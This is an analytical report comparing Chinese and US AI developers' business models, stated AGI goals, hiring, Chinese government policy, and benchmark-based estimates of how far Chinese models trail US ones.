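AI chip rental was the fastest-growing part of Baidu's cloud infrastructure business, up 191%, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Baidu argues for AI applications, but so far its customers mostly pay it for computing power. It also designs its own chips, under the name Kunlun, and expects the M100 to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

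Baidu's longest-running AI project is self-driving cars. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports fully driverless commercial rides in Dubai and road tests in London with Uber and Lyft. The robotaxi project shows that Baidu will fund a project for many years before it makes money, as long as the product is clear from the start.

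Baidu can keep this up for some time. It had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments at the end of September, before subtracting its debts, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026).

### Why a delivery firm and a phone maker train models

In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares the newer Chinese model builders to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games deciding to compete with OpenAI. Meituan and Xiaomi could use someone else's open-weight model for free, so it isn't obvious why they train their own.

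Meituan has been interested in AI since at least 2023, when it bought Light Years Beyond, an AI startup founded by Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen. In September 2025 Meituan released LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters. The design includes "zero-computation experts", which pass a token on unchanged. The model can send easy tokens to these experts and do more processing on hard ones, so the number of active parameters varies from about 19 billion to 31 billion. This saves money for a company that expects huge numbers of simple requests, such as restaurant searches.

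Meituan's strongest motive is probably defensive. If people start ordering dinner through Doubao or Qwen, the assistant's owner can decide which delivery firm gets the order and charge that firm for it. Relying on Qwen would be especially risky because Alibaba competes with Meituan in food delivery. Meituan could keep using an open model it had already downloaded, but it would still depend on a rival to release the next one.

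Xiaomi wants one assistant to work across its phones, appliances and cars. It can train its own model to control these devices and run a small version on the phone. Luo Fuli, who came from DeepSeek to lead Xiaomi's MiMo team, wrote in November 2025 that intelligence would eventually move from language into the physical world, and that her team was pursuing AGI as they understood it. These were the researchers' views, and Xiaomi's business plan doesn't depend on them being right.

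Both companies' models have users outside their own products. Gul reports that MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of its first release. In July 2026 MiMo-V2.5 was the most used model there, ahead of models from DeepSeek and Tencent. LongCat 2.0 reached the top three in June. These rankings mostly reflect use by developers, who can switch to a cheaper model in minutes. They show that Xiaomi and Meituan can build good models, but not that the models have helped their phone and meal delivery businesses.

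### The contest to own the assistant

Most of these firms want to own the assistant people use to search, shop and pay. The owner can decide which shop appears first, as a search engine does now, and charge for that placement. The most recent figures measure different things.

| Product | Owner | Use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 172 million monthly users | December 2025 |
| Qwen app | Alibaba | 250 million people have tried shopping with it | 2026 |
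| Xiaowei | Tencent | 30 million daily users, still in testing | November 2026 |
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | Over 10 million daily users | Early November 2026 |
| Baidu's search app | Baidu | 604 million monthly users | September 2026 |

Doubao was the most popular chatbot in China at the end of 2025, but its user figure is nearly a year old. Baidu's figure counts everyone who opens its search app, whether or not they use AI. Xiaowei's figure is impressive for a product that most WeChat users can't yet get, though Lau wants all of them to have it eventually. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) says Tencent had never disclosed Xiaowei's figure before.

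The ZTE phone showed how hard it is to compete with an assistant that relies on other companies' apps. ByteDance's assistant could read the screen and tap buttons in any app, so in principle it could order from Taobao or reply on WeChat. Within days, some people who let it operate WeChat were logged out, and ByteDance withdrew that function. App owners have commercial reasons to block such an assistant, as well as security ones, since a program that can press any button can also make payments.

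Tencent avoids this problem because Xiaowei works inside WeChat. Merchants already run shops and small apps called mini programs there, and Tencent is connecting Xiaowei to them so that it can complete purchases. Tencent also has WeChat Pay and, with permission, the conversations that Yao considers very useful. Alibaba has Taobao and a close link to Alipay. ByteDance has Douyin's shops and people who already use Doubao habitually. Each company can build a good assistant for its own services but cannot easily build one that works everywhere, so Chinese users may end up with several.

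The winner may not earn much at first. General assistants bring in little revenue in China, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and each answer uses compute. Advertising is the obvious way to pay for them, but an assistant that recommends a single pair of shoes has no results page on which to sell ads. If it takes money to recommend a worse pair, users will trust it less. Commissions on purchases don't require a results page, but they only partly solve the problem of trust.

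### Who pays for open-ended research

All five firms fund AI from their older businesses, and the cost is now high enough to noticeably reduce profits at ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have also moved from chatbots towards agents for work, where customers are more willing to pay. This has brought their product plans closer to those of the AGI startups, because an agent that completes long office tasks needs a more intelligent model than a chatbot does.

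The evidence of funding for open-ended research is strongest at ByteDance, which has a programme for long-term AGI work, a robotics team within Seed, and a founder who talks about 2029. As a private company, it also has no publicly traded shares that could fall after a bad quarter. Xiaomi's researchers talk about AGI, and Meituan's have published some original designs, but there is less evidence that either company would keep funding work with no use in its products. Baidu funds long projects aimed at specific products.

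Tencent lies between these cases. Yao wants an AGI organisation. Tencent's third-quarter research spending rose 42% from a year earlier to 32.4 billion yuan, but the company says it spent the money on upgrading Hunyuan, WeChat's AI and other products. Its clearest contribution to open-ended research is the 20 billion yuan it gave DeepSeek, where Liang Wenfeng decides what to study.

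## Whether Chinese and US developers want the same thing

Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, wants a long-term AGI organisation in China, an aim that would have been ordinary at OpenAI. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and most of the startups state similar goals. Yet many people who study Chinese technology think that China and the United States want different things, and that the race to AGI is mostly American. Much of the disagreement arises because "China" can mean a founder, a company or the government.

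### What the US labs say they are building

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wanted "truly general AI" in as many people's hands as possible, so that a few companies don't end up controlling superintelligence. Euronews (2026) noted that the document gave AGI less emphasis than the 2018 charter had. AGI was prominent again six weeks later in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which named three goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

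Only the automated researcher has a date, March 2028, and OpenAI has changed its description of what it will have by then. In autumn 2025 it planned a system that could do research entirely on its own. By June 2026 it expected AI to do a large part of its research "in tandem" with people, a retreat that The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher" that would work under human supervision.

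OpenAI also announced that it had reached its intermediate goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). That figure measures effort more than results, and people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

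The company's stated reasons are that automated research would make intelligence cheaper for everyone and help people keep AI under control. None of these three documents mentions China, but OpenAI does elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI opposed some copyright rules because it said they would hurt the US in a race with China.

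Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI. It writes of "transformative AI", which it pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and its mission is to help humanity get through the transition safely. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company expects such systems by 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some of the evidence behind such forecasts. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, though Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

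Of the US labs, Anthropic has made the fullest case for staying ahead of China. It wants the US to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, arguing that the countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for using them. It also warns that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that need. Anthropic adds that new military capabilities could reach the field within weeks, and that if the two countries are level, companies will feel pressure to skip safety work.

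These arguments are about what the Chinese Communist Party might do with a powerful model, so most would still apply if no Chinese lab cared about AGI. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Anthropic holds its beliefs about China like religious doctrine, with more confidence than the facts justify.

Google DeepMind has aimed at AGI since before Google bought it. In an interview that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, its co-founder Demis Hassabis called human-level AI "probably three to five years away", which would put it between 2028 and 2030.

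Meta set up a laboratory in 2025 to pursue superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites this example alongside Alibaba. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, speaks of "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own aims, which is close to OpenAI's personal AGI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the universe, and once forecast AGI by 2026.

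### The Chinese statements beside them

| Developer | Stated goal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Anthropic | A safe transition to transformative AI | By 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | 2028 to 2030, on Hassabis's estimate |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | No firm date |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | AGI by 2026, on Musk's old forecast |
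| DeepSeek | AGI | Two, five or ten years from 2024 |
| Zhipu | AGI, then superintelligence | A two-year research plan from July 2026 |
| Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | AGI | No firm date |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | "Far in the future" |
| ByteDance | New approaches to general intelligence | Competing with US labs, not before 2029 or 2030 |
| Tencent | Better products; AGI is Yao's personal goal | No firm date |
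| Baidu | Useful applications | Human-level AI more than ten years from 2024 |

Chinese and US developers have fairly similar goals. After visiting Chinese labs in July 2026, a contributor to Asia Society reported that the labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", and contrasted this with the idea of a conscious or godlike system. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by economically valuable work. Tang Jie sets a higher standard than either, which is original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Definitions seem to vary as much within each country as between the two.

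The dates differ more. OpenAI and Anthropic give 2028, while most Chinese companies give no date or a wide range. The gloomiest Chinese forecast Chan (2026) could find for *Does China care about AGI?* came from a senior DeepSeek researcher, who warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. Yicai Global reports that in June Yao said people in Silicon Valley believe everyone will lose their jobs within two years, whereas he sees AI as a long game.

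Some of this difference probably reflects each company's position. A lab that is ahead and needs to raise enormous sums has a reason to say the goal is near. If a lab that is behind said the same, it would be telling its investors that it is about to lose. US labs also see their own unreleased models, so they may have better information about the next year or two.

Chinese and US developers are more alike in how they use AI to speed up AI research than in how they talk about it. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Anthropic reported about the same share three months later. Tencent also says AI now writes most of its code. These figures show that Chinese companies are trying to do the same thing as US labs, though not that their progress is equal, because a company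 can automate its programming with someone else's model, and code is only part of research. Qian notes that MiniMax never used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that builds better AI.

The statements differ most in their reasons. Liang Wenfeng wants China to originate technology, and Yang Zhilin fears that civilisation would hit a ceiling without AGI. Some Chinese company leaders measure themselves against US labs, as Zhang Yiming did when he told ByteDance's staff to think about competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. But none of them has published an argument like Anthropic's that the other country must stay behind.

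### The case that China is in a different race

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, sets out the best-known version in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The four largest US cloud and internet companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, which he links to the hope of AGI. He thinks Chinese developers are competing on other things:

- Efficiency. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others look for designs that need less computing power. They also store a model's parameters less precisely. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model needs, and Moonshot has trained a model to run at 4 bits.
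- Adoption. Chinese companies give away models to get developers everywhere to build on them. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
- Physical products. Carmakers such as Nio, XPeng and BYD have put voice assistants into their vehicles, several companies sell AI glasses, and robot makers are preparing to produce humanoids by the thousand.

Chan attributes this partly to US limits on chips and a shortage of money, and partly to government policy. Zhao reports that private investors put about $109 billion into US AI startups in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese ones. Zhao argues that a startup with less capital has to find paying uses sooner, and reports that 67% of Chinese industrial firms had put AI into production, against 34% of comparable US firms.

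The investment figures dated quickly. In 2026, DeepSeek alone raised more than twice that $9 billion, although US labs also raised far more than before. The factory figures are limited as evidence about AGI because much industrial AI consists of narrow systems, such as cameras that spot faulty parts. A country can install millions of these without its AI labs changing their plans.

Some scholars go further and doubt that there is a race to AGI at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, titled a paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. American talk of a race reflects a fear that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. The doctrine assumes that AI will take over AI research and speed up progress. A lab six months behind would then fall further behind in ability, because six months would bring more progress than before. The leader would use its better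 models to design weapons and defences until it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a lead could at some point become permanent. The dispute is over whether China is acting as though it believed this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country or company as racing to AGI if it acts mainly to get there before others. A developer can want AGI badly without racing in this sense. DeepSeek is a good example, since its unhurried working culture and open models are hard to reconcile with trying to get there first.

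But US labs don't fit the definition perfectly either. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic thinks the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, stresses that well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree first. A company that sets this condition is still racing until the others agree.

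### The case that the goal is the same

The simplest evidence is what the founders have said. In 2024 Liang called AGI DeepSeek's destination, using the English abbreviation, so the translation is not in doubt. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company's original purpose was to find out what AGI is. Yang chose the name Moonshot because he saw AGI as a moonshot. Eddie Wu of Alibaba described AGI as a system with human-level general abilities. These examples all come from Chan's newsletter, where he writes that Chinese AI leaders talk about AGI "quite frequently". In his Brookings article, however, he calls such talk less common and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. The newsletter is the better guide to the companies, and his argument that China is running a different race is much stronger for the government.

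Founders have commercial reasons to talk this way, and Zhang Peng was speaking shortly before Zhipu went public. The same caution applies to US labs. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it raised the idea of a pause.

Another objection to the "different race" argument is that adoption and robots may be a route to AGI. Qian finds a common plan among Chinese founders, professors and heads of state-backed laboratories. They would first build a model that handles language and images, then teach it to predict how the physical world responds to an action. The model would then control a body, try things out and use the results as training data, which would improve it and start the cycle again. Eddie Wu's third stage, in which AI learns from raw data about the world, is a version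 of this plan. In a study of Wuhan, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly sees the exposure of AI to real-world problems as helping China towards general AI.

On this view, a robot in a factory is both a product and an experiment. Qian admits that the plan also suits China's circumstances, because people in a country with many factories and few advanced chips would like to believe that factories matter more. She thinks Americans have the opposite bias and favour a theory in which software improves itself in a data centre, because they have the chips.

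The two routes have grown closer than Qian's contrast suggests. Liang puts robots last in his roadmap and told investors that the coding agent mattered most for now. Anthropic would say much the same. Zhipu's biggest success has also been in coding. Robots could also be a slower route than one would expect from the number of factories. The Asia Society contributor reported that software and training, not hardware, limit Chinese robots, and that the robot maker Unitree still did about 80% of its assembly by hand.

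Researchers who have worked at US labs, such as Yao, also carry ideas between the countries. Awesome Capital cites CNBC's view that they are bringing the American vision of AGI with them. It also says Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou, a Google DeepMind researcher, to work on Qwen.

### What the companies are hiring for

Job postings are a useful check on all these statements, because a company that advertises for the wrong people wastes its own money. The research organisation Epoch AI has studied postings in both countries. In March, Denain and Hutcheson examined those from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026). In June, Wu, Denain and Ho examined those from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba (*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, 2026).

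The Chinese startups mostly advertised jobs improving language models or building products on top of them. Zhipu also had two robotics openings, in a unit that explores new kinds of model. ByteDance and Alibaba hired across a wider range of areas, including robotics and wearable devices, and Alibaba wanted someone to work on a voice assistant for cars. One of Alibaba's robotics postings listed a passion for AGI as a bonus. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to resources, since a large firm already has suppliers and can afford research that may fail.

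In the US, the biggest change in job openings was in sales. Over the previous year, the share of openings for people who find customers or help them use the products had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Both were advertising for engineers to work inside customers' businesses, which suggests that many customers struggle to use the models on their own.

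| | Chinese companies, June 2026 | US labs, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customer support | One of DeepSeek's 47 openings | 31% at Anthropic, 28% at OpenAI |
| Robotics | Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba | Nine roles at Google DeepMind, seven at OpenAI |
| Consumer devices | ByteDance, Alibaba | Fifteen roles at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind |

These findings don't fit well with the idea that American companies pursue AGI while Chinese companies pursue adoption and physical products. OpenAI and Anthropic are putting great effort into adoption, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hiring people to build robots. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was barely looking for salespeople. The hiring fits better with how soon a company needs revenue and whether it can afford hardware.

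The studies also found that US labs asked for much more experience, an average of 5.5 years against 1.6 at the Chinese companies. Part of the gap comes from how Wu and colleagues counted postings that gave no figure. They treated those aimed at students as requiring no experience, and their notes are inconsistent about whether they did the same for the others. Among postings with an explicit requirement, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, which removes nearly half of the gap.

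The rest has several possible causes. China's education ministry pushes universities to find jobs for graduates through campus recruitment, and campus recruitment postings made up nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering openings. ByteDance, like DeepSeek, looks for students and recent graduates, in its case through a programme called Top Seed. China also has fewer people with five years of experience working on large models. All of this is weak evidence about aims, since a company can hire new graduates to work on either AGI or advertising.

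Job postings also don't show who already works at a company, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Research can shrink as a share of postings even as the number of research jobs advertised grows. If a company goes from 300 openings to 600 while research falls from 15% to 10% of them, its research openings rise from 45 to 60. Comparing sales roles doesn't work for ByteDance's Seed, Alibaba's Qwen or Google DeepMind, because their parent companies do the selling.

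Some plans don't appear in the job postings. Wu and colleagues found no openings for coding work at MiniMax, although foreign programmers were using its models and the company said AI wrote most of its own code. They also found no robotics roles at DeepSeek, although its roadmap ends with robots. Postings also don't show how much computing power a company gives to research, which would be better evidence of its priorities.

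### What the Chinese government wants

The Chinese government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan announced in August 2025, aims to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumer products, health care and education. At Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the plan doesn't mention AGI or chips. He said officials understood the importance of both but put more weight on spreading AI's use. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he gave the targets as more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear how officials will measure adoption.

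Chan gives three explanations for Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI. Officials doubt that present methods will produce it soon. They don't think the first country to build it wins everything, because China has often caught up later, as it did with electric cars. And they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, where the benefit goes to whoever uses it best.

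A month after Chan's February article, the government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能, the term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian argues that here it means AGI, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately. She may be right, but the plan calls only for exploration and its summary omits the line, so this is weak evidence that AGI is a national priority. Qian herself describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will change everything.

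Chan also suggested watching what the government does. A state racing to AGI would import every advanced chip it could get, take control of the country's data centres and keep its best models secret. In early 2026 Beijing instead limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, left data centres with the companies that owned them and promoted open models.

The evidence on secrecy has since become mixed. Xi Jinping repeated his support for open source at the World AI Conference in July, in a speech that several specialists discuss in DigiChina's *Forum*. He also spoke at length about robots, agents and keeping AI under human control, and Kendra Schaefer, one of the specialists, expects stricter rules on what companies can release. The Asia Society contributor notes that Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that officials were considering export controls on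 the most advanced Chinese models. Lab leaders at the conference said nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights.

State funding also supports AI broadly, without a single AGI project. The third national chip fund has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), and some local governments pay up to 80% of a company's cloud computing bill. But government investment funds have historically paid out only about half of what they promised, according to Zhao. The national AI fund, which started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan of registered capital, put less than 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek, a small part of what the company raised. Local officials are judged by their superiors on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so they have little reason to fund open-ended research that might produce results after they have moved on.

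The government has more influence through what it can prevent. Press reports in early 2025 said officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing is also reluctant to let its best AI firms list their shares abroad, which leaves them mainly with Hong Kong and Shanghai. Central and local governments are asking for stakes in startups, but founders who want foreign customers often resist because state ownership makes those customers nervous. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an agent startup with Chinese founders, and China's commerce ministry then announced a review. By July 2026, Tencent was reportedly buying the company for more than Meta had offered.

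Chinese companies and officials want different things on several points. The companies want Nvidia's chips now, while the government wants buyers for domestic chips. One Chinese cloud executive quoted by Anthropic called the effect of Nvidia's chips "huge, really huge". Startups want foreign capital and customers, while officials want to keep technology and talent at home. Officials also want AI to raise output as the workforce shrinks, which a good enough model could do without being AGI.

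The government can make it hard for companies to operate, so they have a reason to describe their work in its terms. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research as part of AI Plus. At Davos, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, praised China as a place to put AI to use. That same month in Beijing, Yang explained why nobody should give up on AGI. Tencent's Dowson Tong told the Davos audience that companies need many kinds of model, not one "big supersystem". A few months later, Yao called for an AGI organisation. Neither company was necessarily being dishonest, since both have to sell products whatever they hope to build later.

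Chinese scientists also influence the government. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must perceive and act in the physical world, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo on AI. The Five-Year Plan encourages technologies including agents, robots and groups of AIs working together, and its list closely resembles the steps to AGI that Chinese scientists had been proposing. If officials come to believe that AGI is near, China will already have companies that want to build it, and officials could begin supporting them by letting them buy more chips.

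## How far Chinese models are behind

In 2026, published estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and US models ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. The lowest estimate is in the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which followed the release of Kimi K3 in July. Ahmed (2026) gave the highest in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warning in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both Chinese and US models improved between those dates, but most of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert scores into time.

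### From scores to months

A model that gets 80% on a test isn't twice as capable as one that gets 40%, and averaging an easy test with a hard one gives a number that means little. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the formula:

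p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here p is the chance that model i solves task j, θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI collects results for dozens of models and finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a capability scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3 to the power of 460/200). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves only 10% of the time, about 58%.

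CAISI measures the lag in months by plotting capability against release date and fitting a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, and for V4 Pro it was about eight months. V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and performed much like GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the US frontier had risen by nearly 60 points a month since GPT-5's release. At that rate, the margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, would equal only two weeks.

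Fitted lines are useful because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model from September is better than a US model from January but worse than one from May. Its lag is eight months counting from January and four counting from May. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 prefers fitted lines to either count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, although a line can also smooth over a real jump.

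### CAISI's tests, from DeepSeek V3.1 to Kimi K3

In September 2025, CAISI published its first comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best US model solved over 20% more than V3.1, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That percentage is relative to the number of tasks V3.1 solved. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real faults in open-source software, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks with a lead of 12 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the gap was about one percentage point.

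Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5, which was three months older, scored 63.0%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%.

The evaluation of V4 Pro followed in May 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's model level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it was about six months behind.

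| Test | Task | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | Not reported | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking-contest problems | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74% | 75% | 79% |
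| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Both Chinese models are close to GPT-5.5 on the last four tests and far behind on the others. A single estimate of the lag in months does not show this difference.

The fall in the gap from eight months to six is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations. The results for GLM-5.2 include ExploitBench, a new cyber benchmark, but not ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

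CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, but only on cyber capabilities. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes also ran K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the best US models finished six or seven times.

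K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The rating also doesn't measure K3's general ability. The Decoder suggests that K3 could be unusually weak at cybersecurity if it learned from Claude's outputs, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests.

### What developers and leaderboards report

Chinese developers' own scores suggest a much smaller gap. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's private software engineering test found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot published a comparison for K3 on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. A company can make its model look better, without falsifying any scores, by leaving out tests on which the model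 does badly.

Public leaderboards also showed the gap closing. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that in June GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to make the global top three on a major benchmark. A month later, K3 passed Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. K3 also cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the supposed US lead of six to twelve months had collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

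Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already concluded that the gap between the top US and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) gave Stanford's figure as 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% and called it the lowest on record. It can't be the lowest if both figures come from the same measure, because Stanford's earlier figure was smaller.

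A percentage is a poor way to express this gap because the rating scales have arbitrary zeros. Arena rates models the way chess federations rate players, with the best at around 1,500 points. A gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, which means users would prefer the stronger model's answer roughly 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though the models had not changed. CAISI's scale has the same problem, and the same calculation on it put V4 Pro 37% behind GPT-5.5.

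Arena's votes also depend on what its users notice. Yao Shunyu has remarked that most people can't feel the difference between this year's chatbot and last year's, and a voter who asks for a recipe learns little about whether the model could rewrite a large program. Stanford's report itself warns of growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several harder tests into one index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 54 in the spring. If the index didn't change in between, Moonshot gained six points in three months, and at that rate it was a few weeks behind GPT-5.6 Sol and a month or two behind Opus 5. It was further behind Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top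 model.

### Epoch AI, METR and the UK institute

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into an index. Every frontier model on that index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models from any country with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) puts the average lag since January at four months and the average difference at 8 index points. These figures seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, and they were released about eight months apart.

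Irregular releases probably explain the mismatch. A closed model may have first reached the open model's level only four months ago, but the newest closed model is already well past it. The shorter figure measures how long someone would have to wait for an open model as good as a given closed one, while the longer figure is a better measure of how much worse the open model is today.

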